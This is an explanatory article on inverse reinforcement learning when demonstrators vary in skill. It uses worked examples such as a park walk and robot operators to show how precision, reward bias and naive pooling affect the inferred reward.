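# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrators of unknown expertise

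## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a numerical score to states and actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of that score as possible. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng can both drive, but they doubt that they could state the weights with any confidence. Showing somebody how to drive is much easier, and IRL uses such demonstrations as data for inferring the reward.

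Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how well the person acts. Somebody who walks through mud may be in a hurry, may not mind mud, or may have taken a wrong turn, and each explanation implies a different reward. Early work mostly assumed that every action was the best one available. Real recordings come from taxi drivers, robot operators and game players of unequal ability, and usually nobody has rated their skill. IRL from demonstrators of unknown expertise addresses this case. A demonstrator is any person or program whose behaviour the learner observes. Much of the literature uses the word "expert" instead, which assumes that the demonstrator is skilled.

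### A walk to the café

A woman walks through a park from the gate to a café. At the gate she can take a paved path and arrive in three steps, or cross a muddy field and arrive in two. The places where she can stand are the *states*, and the moves open to her are the *actions*. A *Markov decision process*, the standard model in this field, consists of the states, the actions, a rule (possibly random) for how each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function and a discount factor. Her *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

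The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t. The *discounted return* is the sum of these discounted rewards over a trip. In this example, γ = 0.5, which is a far steeper discount than usual but keeps the arithmetic short. Reaching the café is worth 8 to her, the field is worth −4, and the trip ends at the café.

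| Route | Discounted café | Discounted mud | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved path | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| Muddy field | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

"Café" and "mud" are *features*, measurable properties of states, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with weights 8 and −4. The middle columns give each route's *feature expectations*, the average discounted amount of each feature that a policy collects. A policy's average return is the sum of its feature expectations, each multiplied by its weight. If she takes the path on 80% of her trips, her feature expectations are 0.15 for the café and 0.1 for mud, and her average return is 8 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.8.

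### Many rewards fit one behaviour

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. Calling the behaviour optimal means assuming that every observed action is the best one available under the true reward, which is known as the *optimality assumption*. For rewards that depend only on the state, this assumption becomes a set of inequalities. In each state, the observed action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture by Oh, derives this from the Bellman equations, which define the value of a state as its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The present state's reward drops out because the demonstrator receives it whichever action they take.

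In the park, the path is the best choice whenever the weight on mud is at most minus a quarter of the weight on the café. If the weight on the café is 8, the weight on mud could be −2, −4 or −400. The rewards that satisfy this inequality form the *feasible reward set*, which is large. More walks of the same kind would not shrink it. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

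One member of the set is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy earns nothing under it, so every policy is optimal, including hers. Scaling gives infinitely many more: multiply both weights by 10 and the returns become 10 and 0, with the path still ahead. (Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the order, so the scaling has to be positive.)

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that attaches a number to each state, and for every step from state s to state s′ add

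γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Let Φ be 10 for the field and 0 elsewhere. Stepping into the field now earns a bonus of 5, and stepping out of it costs 10, which after one step of discounting is 5. The two cancel. Anyone who read the new reward function line by line would think that she loves stepping into mud and hates leaving it, yet both routes have exactly the returns they had before. In general the added terms along any route cancel except for the potential of the starting state, and she cannot choose where she starts. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the shaped reward keeps the same optimal policies. They also proved a converse: apart from positive scaling, any other change can alter which policies are best unless one knows more about the environment.

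Only some of this ambiguity is harmless. Scaling and shaping preserve the ranking of policies in any environment with the same discount factor, but changing the mud penalty from 4 to 400 preserves her choice only in this park. Skalse and Abate (2023) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling and a third operation, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The third operation also allows any reward on steps that never happen, so a bonus for jumping straight from the gate to the café makes no difference unless the park changes to make that jump possible.

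An algorithm that must return one answer therefore needs a tie-break. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin, which a standard linear program can find. This rule excludes the zero reward but adds no evidence. For the single choice at the gate, with both weights limited to between −8 and 8, the margin is widest when both are −8. Those weights describe a walker who dreads the café and takes the long way round to put it off.

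### Allowing for mistakes

Suppose she takes the field once in ten trips. Under the optimality assumption, both routes must now be best, so the mud cost has to be exactly 2, the value at which she would be indifferent. One mistake forces this conclusion despite the nine trips on which she chose the better route, because the model cannot describe someone who usually picks the better action.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. Write Q*(s, a) for the return of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. The probability of each action is then

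P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open in s. A demonstrator who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*, and β is her *precision*. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows she approaches perfect choice. With two actions only the difference in value matters, and at the gate the difference is 1, so the path has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). At β = 0.5 that is 62%, and at β = 3 it is 95%.

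The formula turns behaviour into evidence of graded strength. Compare two hypotheses that are equally likely at the outset: mud costs her 4 (the path is better by 1), or mud costs her nothing (the field is better by 1). One observed walk along the path favours the first hypothesis by exp(β) to 1. For a walker with β = 3 that is about 20 to 1, and for one with β = 0.5 it is about 1.6 to 1. After nine walks on the path and one through the field, the odds for the careless walker have reached only 55 to 1, while for the careful one they are in the tens of billions. What a demonstration is worth as evidence depends on who gave it. (β also trades off against the scale of the reward, since only their product enters the formula.)

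Ramachandran and Amir multiply this likelihood by a prior over rewards to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. They tested the method on simulated agents that were good but imperfect, in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states. One agent stopped learning a little short of the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Compared with Ng and Russell's algorithm, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true reward and produced policies that lost less of it. This is encouraging because neither agent made the Boltzmann errors that the model assumes. But β, which represents the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability, is a fixed parameter that someone has to supply.

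### Matching features with maximum entropy

Another way to derive a model of noisy choice starts from feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng observed that if a learner's policy has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator's, it earns the same return under any reward that is linear in those features. The learner can therefore match the demonstrator's return without learning the reward's weights. However, many policies, and many mixtures of policies, have the same feature expectations.

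*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolved this by choosing the distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy while matching the demonstrated features. This distribution adds no preference among paths beyond what the matching requires. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Fitting the weights means maximising the likelihood of the observed paths. The gradient is the observed feature count minus the count predicted under the current weights, so a feature's weight rises when demonstrators collect more of it than predicted and falls when they collect less. The fitting stops when the two counts agree.

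In the park example, suppose she takes the path on 80% of her trips. The weights start at zero, which makes both routes equally likely. The predicted discounted mud is 0.25 but the observed value is 0.1, so the weight on mud falls. The weight on the café also falls, because the path delays her arrival and the observed discounted value for the café is 0.15, below the predicted 0.1875. The weights settle at about −0.65 for the café and −2.6 for mud. They reproduce the 80% exactly, but the café's weight has the wrong sign. Every recorded trip ended at the café, so the data include no case in which she could have stayed away.

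The path model and the Boltzmann model can disagree about the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues give the case of three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first turning. Their model gives each route a third. A model that chooses action by action splits the probability evenly at the first turning, so the route that stands alone receives half and the other two a quarter each. When outcomes involve chance, the now standard version keeps the entropy idea but works step by step. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, write it as

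π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)), with V_soft(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a′)),

where Q_soft(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V_soft in the next state. It resembles the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The difference lies in the future: Q* presumes perfect action from the next step on, and Q_soft presumes that the same noisy choice continues.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of more than 300,000 segments. On 7,403 withheld trips, the route their model rated likeliest covered 78.8% of the distance that the drivers actually drove. The rival action-by-action noise model did only slightly worse, at 77.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. The test measured only how well the model predicted routes, so the fitted costs may not be what the drivers cared about. The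 researchers also fitted one set of costs to all 25 drivers together.

### Recovering a reward and copying behaviour

Skalse and Abate distinguish two motives for IRL. In imitation learning, the reward is a means to good behaviour, so it hardly matters whether it matches what the demonstrator intended. In preference inference, the goal is to find the reward itself. Imitation learning doesn't always need a reward, since behavioural cloning trains a policy directly to predict the demonstrator's action from the state.

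The difference between the two goals matters when the situation changes. Suppose the park lays a boardwalk over the field, so the mud is gone. The short cut is now worth 2 to her, and the path is still worth 1. A cloned policy keeps to the path. So does a planner that optimises the maximum-entropy weights from above, because those weights make the café mildly unpleasant and the path delays reaching it. If the park also adds a bench by the gate, the same planner stays on the bench forever. With the true weights, or any scaled or shaped version of them, a planner takes the boardwalk in both cases. A learner's *regret* is the return it loses by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. Here the fitted weights have a regret of 0 in the old park, 1 with the boardwalk and 2 once the bench is added.

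Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a main reason to infer the reward is that it carries over when the environment changes slightly, whereas a learned policy can become useless. The reward carries over only if the learner found the right one, and good performance in the original environment is weak evidence that it did. Shaping does not prevent a reward from carrying over. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by showing that shaping remains the only additive change that is safe for optimal policies, even when one knows certain facts about the environment's behaviour. Recovering a reward therefore means recovering it up to scale and shaping, and the demanding test is regret in environments where nobody gave a demonstration.

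### Many demonstrators, no grades

In Beliaev and Pedarsani's set-up, one true reward function r applies to all N demonstrators. Demonstrator i follows a fixed policy π_i and contributes a set D_i of trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions. The learner must estimate r from the pairs (i, D_i), which identify the demonstrator behind each trajectory. It has no ranking of the demonstrators, no confidence scores and no subset marked as reliable. It also has no information about how each π_i falls short of the best policy under r, whether through random slips or a mistaken idea of the reward.

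Because this formulation assumes that all demonstrators share one true reward, it attributes differences in their behaviour to differences in precision. Suppose one regular visitor to the park takes the path on 95% of her trips and another takes it on 62%. A single reward explains both records if the first visitor has a precision of 3 and the second 0.5. The records would fit equally well if both visitors were equally precise and the second minded mud less. The formulation excludes this second explanation by assumption, since the walks alone can't distinguish the two.

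## What it means for a demonstrator to be skilled

Precision, the β in the Boltzmann formula, is only one of the quantities that researchers call "skill" or "expertise". A demonstrator can score high on one and low on another, and a learner that adjusts for the wrong one will infer the wrong reward.

### Choosing reliably

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) defines expertise as the ability to pick the actions that best serve a person's own "internal objective", a definition taken from LaMar's work on students playing an educational game. The paper measures expertise with the noise parameter of a maximum-entropy policy. This parameter is a temperature, the inverse of precision, so low values mean high skill. The simulations use temperatures from 0.01 to 10, which correspond to precisions from 100 down to 0.1.

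The word "internal" in the definition means that skill depends on how well the demonstrator pursues her own preferences. A walker who loves mud and wades through it at every chance is therefore a perfect expert, whatever anyone else wants from her.

Precision is also different from an error rate. A demonstrator with fixed precision can look careless in one task and careful in another, because her error rate depends on how much the actions differ in value. When two actions differ in value by Δ, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with precision β picks the worse one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)) and so loses Δ / (1 + exp(βΔ)) on average. With β = 1.1 and Δ = 1, she errs 25% of the time and loses 0.25 on average. If Δ is 0.1, she errs 47% of the time but loses only about 0.05 on average, because each mistake loses just 0.1. If Δ is 4, she errs about 1% of the time and again loses about 0.05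 on average.

The formula therefore implies that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Consider a surgeon who always decides on the right cut, but whose hands shake so that the blade lands two millimetres away. If her recorded movements count as her actions, the tremor looks like low precision, except that it does not fade as the stakes rise. If her decisions count as her actions instead, her precision is high, and the tremor is part of the environment's rule for how actions lead to new states.

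The second description is better, but it creates another problem. A surgeon who knows she has a tremor will keep a wide margin from an artery. An observer who assumes her hands are steady will think her caution is needless and may infer that she values the margin for its own sake. This case violates the assumption in Carreno-Medrano's method that the person and the robot share an understanding of how actions affect the task.

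### Acting on the wrong reward

Beliaev and Pedarsani add a second quantity. Their demonstrator i acts on the reward r + b_i, where r is the true reward and b_i is the demonstrator's *reward bias*. The probability of an action is then

π_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_soft(s, a)), with Q_soft computed from r + b_i instead of r.

A demonstrator's *accuracy* is how close r + b_i is to r. A demonstrator can be precise but inaccurate, like an archer whose arrows all land together in the wrong place.

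The size of b is a poor guide to the harm it does. The true weights in the park are 8 for the café and −4 for mud. A walker who acts on 16 and −8 has a bias as large as the true reward, yet she ranks every route correctly. She also makes fewer mistakes, since doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β. A walker who acts on 8 and 0 has a smaller bias, but she walks through the mud. A bias that amounts to potential shaping also does no harm. A bias does harm when it changes the order of the policies or shrinks the differences between them. A walker who acts on 4 and −2 still ranks every route correctly, but she makes as many mistakes as if her β had been halved.

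Precision alone cannot describe a driver who takes the same wrong road every morning. Suppose the right road's reward is higher by 1 and he picks the wrong road ten times in a row. With a precision of β = 1.1, the probability of this is about one in a million. If the reward is held fixed, the best-fitting precision is 0, which means he chooses at random, and even then the probability of ten wrong turns in a row is only 1 in 1,024. Adding a bias towards the wrong road to the model can make his choices likely.

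The bias may still be the wrong explanation. The demonstrator may believe that the right road is closed, or may be following a habit. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) describe a driver who knows the way to his workplace and reaches a place next door by driving to work first. They argue that people often choose among familiar routines instead of comparing every possible route. A fitted bias would represent this habit as a preference for the streets around his workplace, and would then predict detours through those streets on trips where the habit has no use.

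### Losing return

One can also measure how much a demonstrator falls short and leave the cause open. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this with the *occupancy measure* d, which records the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action. Multiplying each share by its reward and adding up gives the policy's return, written r·d. The shortfall is

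SubOpt(r, d) = max r·d′ − r·d,

where the maximum runs over the occupancy measures d′ of all possible policies. It is 0 exactly when the demonstrator's policy is optimal under r. The number depends on the scale of the reward, so Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1.

In the ordinary sense, a demonstrator's skill is how closely their behaviour approaches what is best under the true reward. Either low precision or reward bias can cause exactly the same shortfall.

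Suppose the field in the park is muddy one day in four. On muddy days the path is worth 1 and the field 0, as before. On dry days the path is still worth 1 and the field is worth 2. The best policy takes the path on muddy days and the field on dry days, for an average return of 1.75. Ann acts on the true reward with a precision of 1.1. Ben has a very high precision but acts on a mud weight of 0, so his reward bias on mud is +4.

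| | Wrong choices on muddy days | Wrong choices on dry days | Average return | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 25% | 25% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 100% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Every mistake reduces the reward by 1, so the losses are equal. (The occupancy measure in the formula carries a factor of 1 − γ, which would halve both figures.) Taking the route Ann chooses most often in each kind of weather removes her mistakes and reduces the loss to 0. The same rule applied to Ben reproduces his behaviour, mud included, and still loses 0.25. Correcting him requires restoring the mud weight to −4 without changing how he chooses. A learner given only the two losses cannot determine which correction each of them needs.

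Ranking demonstrators does not help when they tie. Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that learn from ranked demonstrations, since demonstrators can perform equally well overall while specialising in different tasks. For example, one cook may be excellent at pastry and poor at sauces, and another the reverse. They could tie in a ranking even though each has something to teach the other.

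Because the loss is an average over everything a policy might do, one success is weak evidence of skill. A beginner who guesses at ten decisions with two options each will get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a large collection of recordings will contain a few such runs. These runs do little harm as demonstrations because the actions were right, even though they were guesses. Lucky outcomes do more harm because they can follow from wrong actions. For example, a cook might forget the timer, but the cake comes out perfect because the oven happens to run cool. A learner that keeps only successful recordings would then include the cook's mistake among its examples of good behavior.

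More recordings of the same person reduce the role of luck. In Carreno-Medrano's simulations, five runs were usually enough to tell whether a demonstrator's skill was low, medium or high. Separating two levels within the low group took many more runs.

### Skill that depends on the situation

A chess player who is strong only in endgames has no single precision. One value fitted to all her moves falls between her endgame precision and her precision elsewhere, so it understates how informative her endgame moves are and overstates how informative her opening moves are. Her average loss also depends on how many of her games reach an endgame.

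Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s) that varies by state. His results are limited and preliminary, and he acknowledges that skill may depend more on the manoeuvre, or on the person's attention and mood, than on the state. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead gives each feature its own precision. A person who steers a robot arm carefully around a laptop but ignores its height above the table would have high precision for the laptop feature and low precision for the height feature. Skill can also change over time, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning.

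Skill may vary in this way because some good actions are harder to find than others. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the Boltzmann formula depends on how good an action is and ignores how hard it is to find that out. They illustrate this with two versions of a maze that contains an orange star and a blue star. The agent heads for the orange star when both are easy to find, but for the blue one when the way to the orange star takes a harder search. The orange star is no further away in the second version, so the values are the same and a Boltzmann model has to predict the same choice in both. An agent that can look only a few steps ahead would switch stars like this, but an optimal agent would not do so under any reward.

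Jacob and colleagues therefore describe skill as an *inference budget*, the number of steps an agent searches before acting. They simulated five agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits of different value. Their method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann precisions fitted to the same agents did not differ significantly from one another. It also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, against 20% for the Boltzmann model. These were ideal conditions, because the simulated agents followed the same model that the method assumes. Even so, the method estimated the reward less accurately than skill, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining wrong predictions to errors in the inferred value of the exits.

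They also fitted budgets to about 75,000 moves from human chess games. As expected, the budgets rise with the player's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. They also rise with the time allowed for each move, so a budget reflects the conditions of play as well as the player. The model predicted 44.2% of moves correctly, slightly more than the 43.8% for a rival model that varied a different setting of the search. The chess study provides little evidence about recovering a reward, because the researchers assumed that every player wanted to win.

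A limited search budget might explain the endgame specialist, because few pieces remain in an endgame and a search of the same size reaches further ahead. A β(s) that is high in endgames would fit most of her games equally well. The two explanations lead to different predictions for an endgame with a very long winning line, which she should find if β(s) is high but miss if her budget is small.

### Unskilled, or wanting something else

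Ben lost 0.25 per trip because the true reward includes a −4 penalty for mud. His "bias" is a mistake only if that penalty applies to him. If he doesn't mind mud, his walks are perfect and nobody should correct them. The recordings are identical in both cases.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in data from real users, who had each drawn preferred roads and restricted zones on the floor plan of a simulated warehouse and then steered a robot through it once. Users 02 and 07 performed similarly on their own maps. Their routes took 130 and 132 steps, each went against the direction of a road 15 times, and neither entered a restricted zone. User 02 spent somewhat more of the trip on the preferred roads. Yet the estimated precision was about 3.3 for user 02 and 1.1 for user 07.

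User 07's figure is an average over two explanations that fit the recording, and it describes neither. The driver may be skilled and indifferent to the preferred roads, or unskilled and indifferent to the restricted zones. A single recording is very little data, but more data does not fix the problem when the assumed reward is wrong. In simulations where the researchers fixed an incorrect reward and estimated only the skill of low-skill demonstrators, going from 20 runs to 40 brought no improvement.

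Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a *planner* that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's competence and all of their mistakes. Any observed policy is then compatible with any reward, because the planner could ignore the reward and always return that policy.

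At least three strange pairs fit Ben, even for an observer who knows his policy exactly:

- He wants nothing, and walks through the field regardless.
- He gets a reward of 1 for each action he takes, and greedily collects it.
- He gets a penalty of 1 for each action he takes, and reliably chooses the worst option open to him.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out these pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are among the simplest pairs that fit the person's behavior, because a realistic account of human error takes a long description. Simplicity depends on the programming language, so they make the argument for "reasonable" languages and call it semi-formal. Watching the person in more environments may not help either. If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it adopts, some reward gives that policy at least half the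 worst possible regret.

The learner needs an assumption from outside the data, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. The Boltzmann formula with a positive β is one, because it excludes people who systematically choose the worst option. Another is that all demonstrators share a true reward, which lets the learner treat a difference between Ann and Ben as an error by at least one of them.

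In Beliaev and Pedarsani's model, the behaviour of demonstrator i depends only on the sum of the shared reward r and the demonstrator's bias b_i, so the demonstrations don't determine how much of that sum is error. Adding any amount to r and subtracting it from every b_i leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that a learner could even set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by bias alone. To prevent this, they penalise large biases, which favours a shared reward near the middle of the rewards the demonstrators act on. That is reasonable if people err in different directions, but if everyone in the park underrates the mud in the same way, the error becomes part of the estimated shared reward.

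If two excellent cooks have different tastes, the assumption of a shared reward is false. Say one acts on a weight of +3 for chilli and the other on −1. The shared weight that minimizes the sum of squared biases is +1, which gives the cooks biases of +2 and −2. Both then count as inaccurate, and a robot that cooks to the shared weight makes a dish neither would choose. But if both work for a restaurant whose customers want a weight of +3, there is a true reward, and the first cook is right while the second has a bias of −4.

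So the case for a shared reward depends on facts about the setting. Lerner considers the assumption fair in an experiment where everyone does the same task with a clearly communicated objective. Jacob and colleagues rely on the fact that chess players want to win. The assumption does not hold for the warehouse users, who each drew a different map of where the robot should go. A robot that assists one of those users needs an estimate of that user's precision, which is how reliably they pursue their own aims. A robot meant to learn one task from all of its operators also needs an estimate of their accuracy, and somebody has to specify the task.

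Lerner proposes two checks on the assumption but carried out neither. The first is to fit a separate reward to each person and see whether these rewards resemble one another more than they resemble rewards from other tasks. Ben would fail this check whether he misjudges mud or likes it, because both produce the same fitted weight. The second is to show people recordings of several runs and ask which one best achieves the goal. This could distinguish the two cases. If Ben picks the path as the better route on a muddy day, he shares the standard and fell short of it. If he picks the field, he may never have shared it.

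## What goes wrong when every demonstration is treated as optimal

Ann takes the worse route on a quarter of her trips, on muddy days and dry days alike. If every trip was optimal, the two routes must be equally good in both kinds of weather. On dry days they differ only in how soon she reaches the café, so the café must be worth nothing to her. On muddy days the field adds mud, so she must not mind the mud either. The learner therefore sets both weights to 0, even though Ann took the better route on three-quarters of her trips.

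Most learners relax the optimality assumption by allowing for mistakes, but they give every demonstrator the same precision. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier work often left the precision parameter β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Naive pooling* fits one reward to all the demonstrations with a single β, as if one demonstrator had produced them, so it treats demonstrations from the best and worst demonstrators as equally good evidence.

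### Matching the average demonstrator

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the policy from naive pooling performs exactly as well as the average demonstrator. Write μ(π) for the feature expectations of a policy π and θ for the true weights, so that the return of π is θ·μ(π). Maximum-entropy fitting stops when the fitted policy has the same feature expectations as the data. If all N demonstrators contribute equally many trajectories, the data's feature expectations are the plain average of theirs, and with enough trajectories

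μ(π_pool) = (1/N) Σ μ(π_i).

Multiplying both sides by θ gives

θ·μ(π_pool) = (1/N) Σ θ·μ(π_i).

The left side is the true return of the pooled policy, and the right side is the average of the demonstrators' returns.

The proof requires the reward to be linear in the features that the learner matches, since otherwise two policies with the same features could earn different returns. It also requires the same number of trajectories from each demonstrator, since otherwise the average is weighted toward whoever records the most. For example, the two park visitors with precisions of 3 and 0.5 earn 0.95 and 0.62 per trip. The pooled policy earns 0.79 if they supply equal numbers of trips, but 0.66 if the careless visitor supplies nine in every ten.

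This average never exceeds the return of the best policy, which always takes the path. Beliaev and Pedarsani add that it never exceeds the return of the maximum-entropy policy for the true weights, but that isn't quite right. That policy has a precision of 1 and makes mistakes too, taking the path 73% of the time, which is less often than these two visitors do on average.

The result is about a policy, and the reward behind a policy can be better than the policy. The visitors' pooled record of 79% implies that the path is better by 1.3, when the true figure is 1. A planner that takes the better route under this reward takes the path every time and outperforms both visitors. Pooled learning also beat the demonstrators' average in Beliaev and Pedarsani's own experiments. In a simulated pole-balancing task, their least reliable demonstrators earned on average 58% of what the best of them earned,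 while inverse soft-Q learning, an IRL algorithm that pooled the recordings, earned 97%. In a harder task, landing a spacecraft, the figures were 46% and 68%.

Slips are easy to correct in this way because a person who slips still chooses the better option more often than not. A mistake that someone makes every time is different. Suppose the learner pools Ann's trips with an equal number from Ben, who never slips but acts as if mud cost nothing. On muddy days, the share of trips on the path falls to 37.5%. On dry days, the share through the field rises to 87.5%. Maximum-entropy fitting then gives these weights:

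| Source of the reward | Café | Mud | Planner's route on muddy days | Planner's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8 | −4 | Path | 1.75 |
| Ann alone | 8.8 | −4.4 | Path | 1.75 |
| Ann and Ben pooled | 15.6 | −2.9 | Field | 1.5 |

Learning from Ann's trips alone recovers the true weights multiplied by her precision of 1.1, which doesn't change the best route. Adding Ben's trips shrinks the mud penalty from half the café's weight to less than a fifth. The field becomes the better route when the penalty falls below a quarter of the café's weight, so the planner now walks through the mud every time. The learner would have done better without Ben's trips.

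Even a learner that knows which demonstrators are worse can infer the wrong reward if there are enough of them. Kim and colleagues prove this with a single choice between a good and a bad action. One nearly perfect demonstrator almost always takes the good action, and the others always take the bad one. The learner assigns each demonstrator a fixed precision, β. Precision acts as a voting weight in this construction, so the fitted reward favours the bad action once the number of bad demonstrators exceeds the good demonstrator's precision divided by theirs. If everyone has β = 1, two bad demonstrators are enough. If the good demonstrator has β = 3 and the others have β = 0.5, it takes about six. The Boltzmann model assumes that nobody systematically chooses the worse option, so it can explain the bad demonstrators only by giving their action the higher reward.

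### Measured damage to the reward

Kim and colleagues also measured the damage in simulation, using a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that each move a traveller from one square to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. They fitted a maximum-entropy reward to the pooled demonstrations at a common β = 1, then calculated how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best under that reward, where 0 is a perfect score.

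Treating every demonstration as optimal gave a shortfall of 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with twenty, each an expert on a different portal. Together the twenty showed the right use of every portal, but each portal was ignored by the other nineteen. On the same data, Kim and colleagues' method, which uses an upper limit on each demonstrator's loss instead of a model of mistakes, cut the shortfall from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. In a second version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. Pooling the demonstrations as if all were optimal then reduced the shortfall from 0.594 to 0.330, while Kim and colleagues' method reached 0.002.

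A constant reward also gets a perfect 0 on this score, since it makes every behaviour optimal. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a useful reward, although a high one like pooling's does mean that something has gone wrong. The researchers avoided this problem in their other experiment, which trained a reward model, built on a small language model, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools (add, subtract and so on). Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote wrong calls for the other four. The test measured how often the learned reward preferred a fully correct solution to one with at most one error. A constant reward would score 0.5. The pooled reward averaged 0.323, so it preferred the flawed solution about two times in three. The rival method averaged 0.702.

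These are the clearest recent measurements of mixed-quality data damaging a learned reward. But they come from the developers of a competing method, and the simulated demonstrators make the same mistakes every time, which is the hardest case for pooling. In a smaller example from Beliaev and Pedarsani, three corners of a grid world carried reward, and faulty demonstrators went to one of them too often. The reward learned from the pooled demonstrations was too high at that corner.

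Most studies of mixed-quality data measure the trained policy instead. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites the RoboMimic study of robot manipulation, in which removing the worst demonstrations from a mixed set could make the trained policy significantly better. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated demonstrators who followed the optimal policy only 5% to 15% of the time. Their method still trained policies about as good as those trained on only the optimal part of the data. It learns a score for how likely each action is to have come from the optimal policy, and uses that score in place of a reward. The score is useful for copying a task but is little evidence of what the demonstrators wanted.

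### Safety against speed

Naive pooling can distort the inferred reward even when no demonstrator is biased. Suppose two people operate the same robot, and both assign a value of 1 to a unit of safety and to a unit of speed. One operator has a precision of 3 and chooses only between options that differ by one unit of safety, picking the safer one 95% of the time. The other has a precision of 0.5 and chooses only between options that differ by one unit of speed, picking the faster one 62% of the time.

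A learner with a common β = 1 asks what difference in value would produce each percentage at that precision. For two options, the answer is the logarithm of the odds:

- safety: ln(0.953 / 0.047) = 3
- speed: ln(0.622 / 0.378) = 0.5

Both numbers are really precision multiplied by value, but the learner takes them for the values themselves.

Suppose the robot can gain two units of speed by giving up one unit of safety. Under the true reward, the trade gains 2 and loses 1, so it is worth taking. Under the inferred reward, it gains 1 and loses 3, so the robot refuses. The robot will refuse any offer of less than six units of speed per unit of safety, though any offer above one is worth taking. More recordings would make the estimates of the two percentages more precise but leave the ratio at six to one.

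The inferred reward picks the right option in both demonstrated choices, so a test on those choices would show zero regret. The error appears only when a new situation requires a trade-off between safety and speed. Ordinary work assignments could easily produce data like this. For example, a haulage firm might give hazardous loads to veteran drivers and parcel rounds to trainees. The veterans would choose consistently when safety was at stake, and a learner that pooled all the drivers' recordings would infer an extreme concern with safety from what was actually skill. If the trainees drove the hazardous loads instead, the same learner would infer that the firm hardly cared about safety.

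### How much one mistake can count

Ghosal and colleagues study the simpler case of a learner that has one demonstrator and misjudges that person's precision. If the learner assumes a precision of β̂ and the person makes a choice that is worse than the best by Δ, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β̂Δ). When Δ = 1, this bound is 0.37 at β̂ = 1 and 0.000045 at β̂ = 10. The likelihood of the true reward therefore falls exponentially as the assumed precision rises.

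A higher β̂ also makes the learner more confident. At β̂ = 0, the demonstration doesn't change the learner's beliefs. As β̂ rises, probability concentrates on the rewards under which the observed choice was best. In the limit, every other reward gets probability 0, including the true reward if the choice was a mistake.

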